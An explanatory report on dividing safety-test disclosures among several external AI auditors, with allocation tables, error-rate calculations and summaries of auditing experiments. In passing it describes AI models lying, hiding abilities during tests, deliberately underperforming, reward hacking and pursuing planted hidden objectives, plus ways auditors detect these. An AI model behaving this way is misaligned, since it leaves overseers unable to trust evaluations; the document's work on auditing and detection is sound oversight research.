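# How Much Safety-Test Information an AI Developer Should Disclose to Several External Auditors

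## What a developer can disclose, and to whom

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, and for unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving users. Developers run most of these tests themselves and keep the results, but many also let outsiders check their safety claims. An auditor, in the broad sense, is any outside person or body that does this checking. Companies also use the terms evaluator and assessor.

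A developer that works with several auditors has to decide what to show each one. It can give them all the same results, divide the results among them, or show one auditor far more than the others. Any disclosure might help an auditor find a fault that the developer overlooked or would rather not mention. Every disclosure also has a drawback, such as a risk of leaks, a lost trade secret or a week of work for an engineer.

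### The kinds of safety-test information

Test scores are only a small part of what an auditor might want. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, list more than thirty sources of evidence. The main kinds, roughly from the easiest to hand over to the hardest, are:

- headline scores, such as the share of questions a model answered correctly on a test of laboratory biology
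- attestations, in which the developer states something about its tests without showing them (OpenAI once attested to METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own)
- test methods, such as the exact prompts, the sample size and the scoring rules
- raw transcripts, such as the full record of a red-teaming session, where testers try to get a model past its safeguards
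- access to the model, including "helpful-only" versions that lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests
- model internals, such as weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and activations (the values a model computes while it handles an input)
- training records, such as an estimate of how much hazardous material slipped past the filters on the training data
- details of safeguards, such as the threshold at which a filter blocks a request
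- internal documents, such as incident reports, board minutes and the emails in which somebody approved a release
- talks with staff, from formal interviews to unplanned conversations

A developer can disclose very different amounts of information about the same test. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which reports the METR attestation, grades disclosure of internal tests by depth. At the shallowest level, the developer only states its findings. At a deeper level, it describes its method, sample size and margins of error, and at the deepest, it provides full reports and transcripts. The transcripts matter because an auditor cannot tell from a low score alone whether the model lacks a weapons-related skill or the testers did a poor job of drawing it out.

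The sensitivity of evidence does not closely match its usefulness. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) rates each source of evidence by confidentiality. It rates organisation charts low, board minutes and staff interviews medium, and system logs and model architecture high. It also rates internal reports low and evaluation results high, even though internal reports include the results of experiments. The same finding could therefore receive either rating, depending on which document contains it, so a developer would have to classify its material item by item.

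### How an auditor differs from a tester, a regulator and a reader

Internal testers work for the developer and know its systems well. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), professional standards expect internal auditors, the staff who check their own company's procedures, to have unrestricted access to records, systems and people. But insiders lack distance from the company. Brundage and colleagues worry about groupthink, and about the conflict of interest when a company that wants to release a model also judges whether it is safe enough to release. Outside auditors have more distance but are rarely fully independent, since many rely on the developer's goodwill for access and some rely on the developer for money.

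A regulator has legal powers, whereas an auditor normally has a contract that the developer helps to write. Illinois has narrowed this gap. On 6 July 2026 its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the first US state law to make large AI developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the comparable rules in California, New York and the European Union rely mainly on what developers write about themselves. Under the Illinois act, the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that this includes unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. The duty starts in 2028, according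 to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which was written before the signing.

The public sees only what the developer or the auditor publishes. Some of the material is dangerous to publish, even though publishing everything would let anyone audit. For example, a transcript in which a tester extracts working instructions for a toxin would give readers those instructions. Publication can also ruin a test, because the questions may end up in the training data of later models, which could then score well because they have seen the questions, or badly if a developer wishes. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for maximum transparency by default but, according to a summary by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, still allows evaluators to withhold weapons-related datasets and methods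 for breaking safeguards.

Auditors can see such material because a developer can vet them, bind them to secrecy, log which files they open and sue them if they talk. They also have the expertise to interpret it, which most readers lack. The drawback is that the public receives a report whose conclusion depends on facts the report leaves out. Buck, who writes about risk assessment at the AI safety organisation Redwood, calls this "evidence-laundering", though not as an insult.

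Buck also separates auditors who produce new facts, for instance by attacking a model's safeguards, from auditors who weigh facts that others produced. Someone attacking the safeguards mostly needs the model, while someone weighing a safety argument needs the reports, the transcripts and access to the people who wrote them. Buck suspects that outsiders will generate only a small share of the relevant facts when the risks are greatest. If that is right, auditors will work largely from the developer's own material, so what the developer chooses to hand over will matter a great deal.

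### The allocation table

An allocation is a record of which auditor receives which information. Take a made-up developer with three auditors, one specialising in biology (A), one in cybersecurity (B) and one in company governance (C), and six items to disclose:

| Item | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of results | yes | yes | yes |
| Test methods | yes | yes | yes |
| Access to the model | yes | yes | yes |
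| Biology transcripts | yes | no | no |
| Cyber transcripts | no | yes | no |
| Staff interviews | no | no | yes |

In this table, every auditor gets the common material plus a specialist part. Changing the entries gives three other cases. If every cell is "yes", every auditor gets everything. If each item goes to only one auditor, and each auditor gets two items, the auditors get equal but different parts. If A gets all six items while B and C get only the summary, one auditor gets most of the material.

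| Case | Items received by A, B, C | Different items disclosed | Disclosures in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets everything | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Equal but different parts | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 6 |
| One auditor gets most | 6, 1, 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Common material plus specialist parts | 4, 4, 4 | 6 | 12 |

A "disclosure" in the last column means one item given to one auditor. An allocation is even when all auditors receive the same amount of material, though the material may differ, so only the case where one auditor gets most is uneven. Overlap is the material that at least two auditors receive. All six items overlap when every auditor gets everything, three in the mixed case, one in the uneven case and none in the split.

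Proposals for AI audits include versions of several of these. For the most demanding audits, Brundage and colleagues want several separately chosen teams, each with full access to the organisation. They also describe compartmentalisation, where different auditors learn about different parts of a company. Homewood and colleagues consider pairing a large accounting firm with a specialist in AI testing, either under separate contracts or with one firm hiring the other. A lead firm that hires specialists could easily receive the most information, although the contract alone does not determine which auditor sees what.

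The total disclosed and its distribution are separate choices. In all four cases the same six items leave the developer. Suppose instead that it gives all three auditors the summary, the methods and access to the model, and nothing else. That makes nine disclosures, more than in the split or the uneven case, yet the auditors between them hold half as much. A developer could truthfully announce that it had "expanded auditor access" after a change in either quantity. It also means that a fair comparison of even and uneven allocations has to hold the total fixed; otherwise the better allocation may simply be the one with more in it. (Counting items is crude, of course. One set of transcripts may be worth more than everything else on the list.)

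### Missed faults, false alarms and belief

Disclosure is worthwhile if it produces assurance, meaning justified confidence in a safety claim. Assurance depends on how likely an audit is to miss a real fault and how likely it is to raise a false alarm. The terms "false positive" and "false negative" are best avoided here because the literature uses them in opposite ways. Charnock and colleagues use "false positive" for a result that overstates a model's danger, while Homewood and colleagues use it for one that wrongly passes a company that broke its own rules.

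Let *p* be the probability of a fault before the audit, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. If the audit reports nothing wrong, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a fault is there anyway:

P(fault, given a clean report) = *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

If *p* is 20% and *f* is 5%, a clean report from an audit that misses half of all faults lowers the probability of a fault to about 12%, and one from an audit that misses a tenth lowers it to under 3%. A clean report from an audit that misses 95% leaves the probability at 20%, however long the report is, because such an audit raises the alarm 5% of the time whether or not there is a fault.

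False alarms make an audit's reports less credible. With a miss rate of one half and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a reported fault is real about 71% of the time. If the false-alarm rate rises to 20%, that figure drops to 38%, and the developer has some excuse for ignoring its auditors. When several auditors work on the same model, a fault is missed only if none of them reports it, but a false alarm from any one of them may be enough to delay a release.

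Charnock and colleagues expect wider access to reduce both kinds of error, and they also want it to help governments, customers and the public believe the result. Low error rates alone do not ensure this, because the formula requires a value for *m*, which outsiders cannot estimate without knowing what the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues propose graded assurance levels partly for this reason, so that readers of a report know what the auditor had to take on trust. An auditor who is shown more in private may catch more faults without the public gaining any way to check the conclusion.

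### What makes disclosure costly

A developer can give the same transcript to several auditors, because one auditor reading it does not use it up. Disclosure is limited by what else might happen to the transcript once it is shared, and by the staff needed to hand it over safely.

Disclosing information to auditors creates a risk of leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an Amazon Web Services insider noticed a misconfiguration during a security compliance review and later used it to access data from the bank Capital One. The count is weak evidence of how likely a leak is, because it doesn't include the number of outside engagements that went smoothly, and Homewood and colleagues think abuse by reviewers is unlikely. But the risk grows with the number of recipients. If each auditor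 independently has a 2% chance of leaking an item, giving it to three auditors instead of one raises the chance of a leak from 2% to almost 6%.

A developer's trade secrets can leak even if no one steals a file. Charnock and colleagues point out that an auditor who sees the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words may be able to work out details of its architecture. An auditor with several clients may also unintentionally carry know-how from one developer to a rival. A malicious auditor with access to a helpful-only model could use it to plan a cyberattack, for example. Privacy law and export controls may also prevent a developer from sharing certain material with some auditors, even if it wants to.

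Disclosure also takes staff time. Employees have to redact documents, sit in interviews, answer follow-up questions and supervise visiting auditors, and lawyers may want to check what goes out. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that even their lightest kind of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and the next one up $1 million or more. Some of this work is done only once per item, since a redacted transcript can go to a second auditor without further redaction, but vetting and supervision must be repeated for each auditor. Splitting material among auditors reduces leak risk, but it may therefore reduce staff time much less than it reduces the disclosure count.

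Developers can reduce the risks with on-site reading rooms, accounts that expire and logs of every file opened, though these measures take staff to run. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the benefits of wider access might still outweigh the drawbacks, given that companies already volunteer for outside assessments. That argument seems weak, because volunteering shows only that companies think the access they now grant is worthwhile, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes them as reluctant to grant access to their models. Other industries provide better evidence. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on AI system audits, observes that many sectors have concerns about intellectual property, and that these have not kept auditors out.

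The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, is more cautious and wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary". Illinois requires developers to hand over everything "reasonably necessary". Although the two standards differ in tone, both depend on how much an auditor needs to see for a clean report to be meaningful.

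## How much information one auditor needs

How much information one auditor needs depends mostly on what the auditor is looking for. The best measurements are in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, for which Salil Goyal, Sarah Cen and Daniel Ho ran simulated audits and varied access to the inside of the model, data (how many of the model's answers the auditor gets) and computing power.

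The "auditor" in these simulations is a probe, a small neural network trained to do a single audit task. A bigger probe represents an auditor with more computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's answer. The next level adds the score behind the answer or, for a language model, the probabilities of the words in its reply. Higher levels add hidden layers, the intermediate stages of the model's calculation, starting with the one nearest the output. Goyal, Cen and Ho trained probes 64 times on every combination of computing power, access and data, and tested them on unseen cases. If a probe with a lot of data and little access does as well as one with little data and a lot of access, an auditor could in principle accept more of one in place of the other.

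### Fairness gaps, manipulated answers and lies

A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, such as men and women who apply for a loan. Goyal, Cen and Ho built 1,650 small classifiers from artificial data and had probes estimate the gap of each. Letting the probes see the hidden layers helped only slightly, reducing the average error by 0.01 to 0.03 on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Using larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Going from 4 queries to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the probe was large enough to use them. This is as expected, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who can already see outputs mainly needs more of them.

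A dishonest developer can also manipulate answers by running the model on an input other than the auditor's query and reporting that response instead. The probes had to detect this substitution in another 1,500 small classifiers. Their score is the AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

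With only the model's yes-or-no answer, probes stayed at about 0.5, however large they were and however many queries they had. The raw score behind the answer added 0.08 on average and the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it retains traces of what the developer really fed the model. Extra queries stopped helping much at around 100 per model. (These averages include probes with a single query per model, which did little better than guessing, so they understate what a well-supplied auditor could do.)

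To avoid detection, the simulated developer chose a substitute input for which the model was about as confident as for the real one. Goyal, Cen and Ho also tested a cruder developer that picked the nearest input with the opposite answer, and the auditor could then detect the substitution almost perfectly from the raw score alone. So the access an auditor needs depends partly on how hard the developer tries to fool it, which the auditor won't know in advance.

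Only the lie-detection task used real language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (the numbers are billions of parameters). The lies come from Liars' Bench, a collection of labelled replies. A user asks whether a simple statement is true, such as that Bishkek is a city, and a separate instruction tells the model to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe's input includes the question and the reply but not the instruction. The table gives the AUROC of the largest probes, averaged over the four models.

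| What the probe sees | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Also word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Also one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Also five more hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Nearly all the benefit of hidden layers came from the first one, and the next five together added less than 0.02. More transcripts partly substituted for hidden layers. Probes with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers reached 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 they reached with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

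The averages hide large differences between the models. For Qwen, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer beat 3,000 transcripts without one (0.98 against 0.88). For Mistral, the 3,000 transcripts did better (0.88 against 0.85), so an auditor of Mistral could make up for missing access with more data. A regulator that set a minimum level of access based on tests of one model could easily get it wrong for another.

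All of these results are for the kind of lies the probes were trained on. Goyal, Cen and Ho then tested the same probes on other kinds, in which the model denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question, deliberately picked a wrong option, or misdescribed its own character. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the familiar lies and 0.67 on the new ones. On the deliberately wrong options, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More transcripts made probes with hidden layers slightly worse at detecting new lies on average, but improved them in four of eleven combinations of model and lie. On the wrong-option lies, access beyond the word probabilities also made the probes worse.

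The probes probably overfit. They had learned to recognise a model instructed to lie, and extra material made them more specialised. This is a bad way for an audit to fail, because an auditor with a near-perfect record on familiar lies would feel justified in issuing a clean report, even though they would be guessing about unfamiliar ones.

The general pattern in these results is more useful than the exact figures, which are not suitable for an access agreement. Two of the three tasks used toy classifiers with five input numbers, and every probe trained on labelled examples of the fault, which a real auditor seldom has. A human auditor, unlike a probe, can also invent a new test halfway through an audit. The experiments left out model weights, training data and internal documents.

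### When one resource can replace another

Goyal, Cen and Ho suggest that a developer unwilling to open up its model might offer more data or computing power instead. But Charnock and colleagues write that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable". For example, they expect that even with the full training data, an auditor who can only query the model will find it very hard to detect a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. They also suggest, however, that deeper access could partly make up for a short evaluation, because word probabilities give more precise results from fewer samples.

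The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because extra queries can replace access to internals when the answers contain some information about the fault. A model's outputs contain plenty of information about its fairness gap, so more outputs give a better estimate. A yes-or-no answer contains no usable information about a swapped input, and in the simulations 1,400 such answers per model were no more useful than one. A developer can therefore reasonably offer extra queries instead of internals in the fairness audit, but not in the manipulation audit, where they would be useless.

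### The search for a hidden objective

Access also seems to have decided the result of an auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), a paper by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues that Goyal, Cen and Ho cite. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known errors in reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

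The game involved human auditors, so it is closer to a real audit than the probes are. But it was small, and the only team without access may have been less skilled or less lucky. The successful teams had both weights and training data, so a developer can't tell from the result which of the two to disclose, although they expose quite different secrets. The organisers had also planted an objective, whereas an ordinary auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

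### Extra context for an automated auditor

Auditors given more material can also find less. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues tested this in *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) using Petri, a tool in which one language model audits another. The auditor model invents a scenario, plays both the user and the software environment, and tries to provoke a particular kind of misbehaviour. Judge models then score the transcript from 1 to 10.

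Slater and colleagues paired two auditor models (GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5) with two targets (Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash) and ran about 20 audits for each of the four pairs in each condition. Some auditors got no extra material, while others got either a real codebase for inspiration or transcripts of the target's answers on a related benchmark.

The clear effects were all on reward hacking, which in this experiment means using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible coding task. With the codebase, average scores in the two pairs with Grok as auditor fell from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8. Scores in the two pairs with GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor were already at the bottom of the scale, so they could not fall. Transcripts raised the scores in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

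However, the transcripts themselves may have contributed little to the increase, because Slater and colleagues got most of it by supplying only the abstract of the benchmark paper. Apparently the auditors gained more from a short explanation of reward hacking than from records of the target doing it. The effect of the transcripts also disappeared when the experimenters framed the same behaviour differently, while the drop with a codebase recurred in three of the four pairs. Neither the transcripts nor the codebase had a consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful instructions.

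A lower score with the codebase could mean that the auditor was tied to one setting, had less room to invent scenarios, and so missed real misbehaviour. It could also mean that the scenarios without a codebase were so artificial that they provoked cheating that ordinary work would not. The second explanation has some support, because the judges rated Grok's reward-hacking scenarios as more realistic with the codebase (8.3 against 6.8 when DeepSeek was the target). Telling which audit was better would require knowing how often the target cheats in real use.

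The experiment is weak evidence about human auditors, who can skim a codebase and set it aside if it doesn't help. But people run out of time too. Charnock and colleagues point out that extra information loses value in a short evaluation because auditors are unlikely to get through it. Two outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had less than a week. People may also defer to the conclusions a developer supplies with its evidence.

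So extra disclosure may do harm, but this doesn't give developers a good excuse to withhold material. Auditors can choose to start without the material and read it later only if they have received it.

### Two scales for access and assurance

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for outside tests of dangerous abilities. Each level includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Main information about it | Suggested use |
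|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, visible reasoning, versions without safeguards | Statements about internal test results, a description of the safeguards | Minor updates, low-risk models |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, word probabilities, filter responses | The methods behind the test results | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Activations and other internals, full access to the filters | Full test reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data | Step changes in ability, or when a release depends on the audit |

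At AL1, an auditor can report little more than that it found no obvious vulnerability. At AL2, it can add that targeted attacks and further training failed to bring out a dangerous ability. At AL3, it can also check the developer's reported results against the records and look inside the model for hidden abilities. Charnock and colleagues want auditors to have at least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2, and longer at AL3. They match the levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but acknowledge that others may read the code differently.

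The labels are a little misleading. AL2 is meant to provide "substantial information", but it includes no more about training data than AL1 because Charnock and colleagues knew of no developer that had disclosed more. The scale therefore partly reflects what companies were willing to share in January 2026, which is a poor guide to what an auditor needs.

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much a reader can rely on a conclusion about a whole company.

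| Level | Duration | What the auditor can conclude, for example | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Standard tests found no sign of a dangerous ability in one system | Most of what the company states |
| AAL-2 | Months or more | The company's test results hold up when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Unsampled areas resemble the sampled ones, and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor |
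| AAL-3 | Years | There were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The company is complying with agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Nobody has a completely new method of evasion |

An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the developer's tests, so it can catch a developer that reported only its favourable results, but it would probably miss a hidden training run. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They thought the top two levels might be feasible in 2027 with heavy investment, at a cost of several million dollars a year.

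Levels with the same number on the two scales aren't equivalent. An AAL-1 auditor already sees logits, the raw scores a model uses to choose its words, but Charnock and colleagues leave them out of AL1. A five- or six-week test could qualify as AL3, whereas AAL-3 requires years of oversight and the authority to examine anything in the company.

Both scales also rest on expert judgement. Nobody has measured how many faults auditors miss at each level. It seems reasonable to expect fewer misses at higher levels, but the gains from one level to the next may be very uneven. In the lie-detection experiment, access to one hidden layer gave an auditor almost everything that full access would have.

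### Working back from the claim

The better way to decide what to disclose is to start from the claim, list the ways it could be false, and identify what would reveal each of them. A level is a bad basis for that decision, though it is convenient for describing an audit afterwards.

Suppose a developer claims that none of its products can give a novice useful help with making a dangerous pathogen, and that it bases this on tests of its newest model. The list might begin like this:

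| How the claim could be false | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The testers did a poor job of drawing out the ability | Test methods and transcripts, and a helpful-only model for the auditor's own attempts |
| The model hid the ability during testing | Permission to fine-tune the model, or access to its activations |
| The developer reported only its favourable runs | A complete record of runs, and the means to repeat a sample |
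| The deployed version differs from the tested one | Change records, and a way to compare the two versions |
| The ability appears only when the model can use search or other tools | Access to the whole product, with the tools switched on |
| An older or customised model has weaker safeguards | A list of every model and version in use |

The last three rows are examples of what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, where an auditor is right about the part it examined but wrong about the whole. A list of the models in use might reveal a badly protected older model, which more access to the newest model's internals would not, and the list is far less sensitive than weights or activations.

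The same reasoning explains much of why returns to access diminish. Let *wᵢ* be the share of possible faults that arise in way *i*, and *dᵢ* the chance that the audit catches a fault of that kind. The miss rate is then

*m* = Σ *wᵢ*(1 − *dᵢ*)

Say that poor testing accounts for half of the possible faults, selective reporting for 30% and a mismatch between versions for 20%, and that the audit catches these with probabilities of 90%, 50% and zero. It misses 40% of faults. More model access might raise the 90% to 99%, but the miss rate would only drop to 35.5%. Change records that gave the auditor an even chance of noticing a version mismatch would bring it down to 30%. (The figures are invented, and nobody could estimate real ones with much precision.)

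The auditor should write the list of faults, or at least add to it, because a developer can't list faults it hasn't noticed and may prefer to omit some that it knows about. Even then the list will be incomplete. The lie-detecting probes did very well on known kinds of lies and badly on the rest, so an auditor also needs some time and access to explore without looking for a particular fault.

An item is worth disclosing if it would reveal a fault that the auditor would probably miss with the rest of the material. A single auditor has roughly enough once the remaining items only cover the same faults again. If the developer refuses to disclose everything that would reveal a particular fault, the auditor should narrow its conclusion accordingly. For example, if a developer won't show its change records, the auditor can give a clean report on the version it tested, but not on the version customers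 use.

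## Dividing test results among auditors

A developer with several auditors could give each one all of its test results. If it won't, perhaps because of leak risk or staff time, it has to divide a limited number of results among them. In the simplest version of the problem, the total is fixed and no two auditors receive the same result, so one auditor can get more only if another gets less.

Auditors find more faults when the developer splits the test results evenly if each auditor can learn most of what it would learn from the full set from a small share. Giving most of the results to one auditor works better if an auditor needs many of them before it can find anything. But how the developer groups the results may matter more than the size of the shares, because some faults only show up when one person reads two results side by side.

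### The condition for an even split

Let *d*(*x*) be the chance that an auditor finds a particular fault when it receives an amount *x* of the material. Assume for now that the auditors are equally good and that their errors are independent. Two auditors with amounts *x₁* and *x₂* then both miss the fault with probability

P(missed) = (1 − *d*(*x₁*)) × (1 − *d*(*x₂*))

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is easier to compare across splits. If *h*(*x*) = −log(1 − *d*(*x*)), then

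−log P(missed) = *h*(*x₁*) + *h*(*x₂*)

and the best split is the one with the largest sum.

Suppose the developer starts from an even split and moves one page from the second auditor to the first. If *h* is concave (its curve flattens as *x* grows), the first auditor gains less from the page than the second loses, so the move does harm, and moving more pages does more harm. If *h* is convex (its curve gets steeper), the first auditor gains more than the second loses, and moving more pages keeps helping until the first auditor has them all. The rule holds for any number of auditors because the same reasoning applies to each pair.

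The table applies it to two auditors and a total of 1. The curves are invented for illustration and don't come from any study.

| Chance that an auditor with share *x* finds the fault | Even split | Everything to one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6√*x* | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 1 − 0.4ˣ | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.6*x* | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 if *x* is at least 0.75, otherwise zero | 0 | 0.80 |

With 0.6√*x*, half of the material gives an auditor a 42% chance of finding the fault, and two such auditors together reach 67%. (Strictly, *h* is concave here only up to an *x* of about 0.69, but the even split still beats the others.)

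If an auditor who reads a fraction *x* of the pages has a 1 − 0.4ˣ chance of finding the fault, it makes no difference how the pages are divided, because each page has the same independent chance of exposing the fault to whoever reads it. An even split is better only if an auditor's returns diminish faster than this, for example because the auditor gets tired or the pages repeat one another. If returns are constant, as in 0.6*x*, it is better to give one auditor all the pages, because with an even split both auditors find the fault 9% of the time and the second discovery adds nothing.

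The result in the threshold example depends heavily on where the threshold lies. If half of the material were enough, the fault would be found 96% of the time under an even split. With a total of 2 and three auditors, equal shares of two-thirds leave every auditor below the threshold, but if two auditors receive 1 each and the third receives nothing, the fault is found 96% of the time. So if there is a threshold, the developer should get as many auditors over it as the material allows, even if others receive nothing.

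A developer won't know which curve applies, and different faults may follow different ones. If most faults follow 0.6√*x* and the rest follow the threshold, giving everything to one auditor is better once the threshold faults make up about 8% of the total, because an even split does 7 percentage points better on the first group but 80 points worse on the second. With less extreme curves, the even split could easily be better.

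Differences in skill also favour uneven shares. If one auditor has a 0.6√*x* chance of finding a problem when given a share *x* of the material, and the other is half as likely to find it with the same share, the best split gives the better auditor about 95% of the material. A second active auditor adds false alarms. If each independently raises one 5% of the time, at least one will do so almost 10% of the time.

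Real auditors also tend to miss the same faults, so extra auditors help less than the multiplication implies. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) includes a calculation in which the chance that a fault goes undetected stops falling after three or four auditors.

The simulations in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* suggest diminishing returns in lie detection and something like a threshold in manipulation detection, where extra queries were useless unless the auditor had access to more than the yes-or-no answer. If a developer gave one auditor many queries and another the model's internals, the extra queries would therefore not have helped detect manipulation.

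But these simulations had one auditor at a time, and their scores are not probabilities of finding a fault, so they can suggest the shape of *d*(*x*) but not its values. Goyal, Cen and Ho mention, but didn't test, the choice between a few embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with deep access, and a large number of more independent auditors with limited access.

### Faults that show up in only one document

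If a fault leaves traces throughout the material, it makes sense to multiply the auditors' chances of missing it. For example, if a model habitually flatters users, either auditor could notice this in their own half of the transcripts.

Other faults might show up in only one document, such as an email in which a manager approved a release before the tests had finished. If the developer divides its files without overlap, exactly one auditor receives that email. The auditors' chances of finding the fault are then no longer independent. The fault is found only if the auditor who has the email reads it and realises what it means, so the size of the auditors' shares doesn't matter in itself.

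An even split works better here because the auditors have limited reading time. Suppose there are 1,000 documents and each auditor has time to read 600. An auditor given all of them has a 60% chance of finding the email, unless it can guess where to look. Two auditors given 500 each will together read all of them, including the email.

Differences in expertise may justify an uneven division. A governance specialist would see at once what is wrong with an email that a biologist might take for routine correspondence. The developer should then send the emails to the governance specialist, even if that auditor receives much more material than the others.

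### Results that reveal a fault only together

Complementary evidence consists of results that reveal a fault only when one auditor reads them together. Suppose a developer has four results to distribute: a test record and a change record for its biology safeguards, and the same two records for its cybersecurity safeguards. The biology test record shows that version 14 of the model refused every dangerous request, while the biology change record shows that customers use version 16, which has a looser filter. Neither record is alarming alone, since developers routinely adjust filters, but an auditor with both would see that the tests don't cover the version customers use.

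If the developer deals out the four results at random, the chance that one auditor gets both biology records depends on the sizes of the shares:

- With two results each, the chance is 1/3. Whoever holds the test record has one other result, and it is equally likely to be any of the remaining three.
- With three and one, the chance is 1/2. The pair stays together unless the result that goes to the other auditor is one of the two biology records, which happens half of the time.
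- With four and none, the pair is certain to stay together.

In general, if auditor *i* receives *sᵢ* out of *N* results, the chance is

P(together) = Σ *sᵢ*(*sᵢ* − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

When there are many results, the chance that one auditor receives both results in a pair is close to the sum of the squared shares. This chance is about 25% for an even split among four auditors and 68% for an 80/20 split between two. Faults that take three results to spot are even harder to catch. If two auditors split a large set of results equally, the chance that one of them holds all three is only about 25%.

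Uneven shares therefore look much better when the division is random. But a developer doesn't have to deal out its results like playing cards. It can choose which ones go together, and there are two obvious ways to do so:

| | Divided by document | Divided by claim |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor 1 | Both test records | Both biology records |
| Auditor 2 | Both change records | Both cybersecurity records |
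| Does one auditor see the biology fault? | Never | Always |

Both divisions are perfectly even. Dividing by document is actually worse than dividing at random, and dividing by claim does as well as giving everything to one auditor, with half as much material in each auditor's hands. So a developer with a limited total should put everything that bears on one safety claim before the same auditor, and only then worry about equal shares. (A developer that already knew about the fault could separate the two records on purpose.)

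Developers will probably be tempted to divide the evidence by document anyway, because different departments keep different documents. The testing team has the transcripts, the engineers have the change records and the legal department has the board minutes. If each department deals with its own auditor, the developer will have divided its evidence by document without anyone deciding to.

Dividing results by claim can also hide a fault that spans several claims. A model that deliberately underperforms in tests might fail a few easy questions in biology and a few in cybersecurity. Each auditor could attribute the few failures it saw to chance, while an auditor with both sets might notice the pattern. The developer could give one auditor a small part of the material on every claim, such as the question-by-question scores from all tests, or it could let the auditors compare their findings. Some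 items, such as a list of all models in use, are relevant to almost every claim, so the developer can't keep the auditors' material completely separate without weakening at least one audit.

Shared audits are already common for AI systems built from several components. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* reports that more than two-thirds of the audits it reviewed divided joint evaluation duties among several parties, whose roles varied by expertise and access. The review argues that this weakens the audits' legitimacy, in contrast to fields such as aviation, where external auditors have defined roles and compulsory training. Its objection is that responsibility is unclear, and it doesn't show that the divided audits missed more faults. Dividing test results by claim would help make responsibility clearer, because one auditor would be accountable for each claim.

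### Experiments with several AI auditors

No published experiment or formal model seems to vary how a developer divides its own test results among AI auditors. The closest work is about fairness, and it studies dividing queries to a model rather than test results.

*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 auditors who each sent their own queries to a language model. The model classified online comments as toxic or harmless, and each auditor estimated the gap between how often it flagged comments about Christians and comments about Muslims. The true gap was about 23 percentage points. When all auditors had a similar mix of comments, the middle 90% of their estimates spanned 14 percentage points. When the mixes differed strongly, the estimates spanned 181 points out of a possible 200, and many auditors found a gap in the wrong direction.

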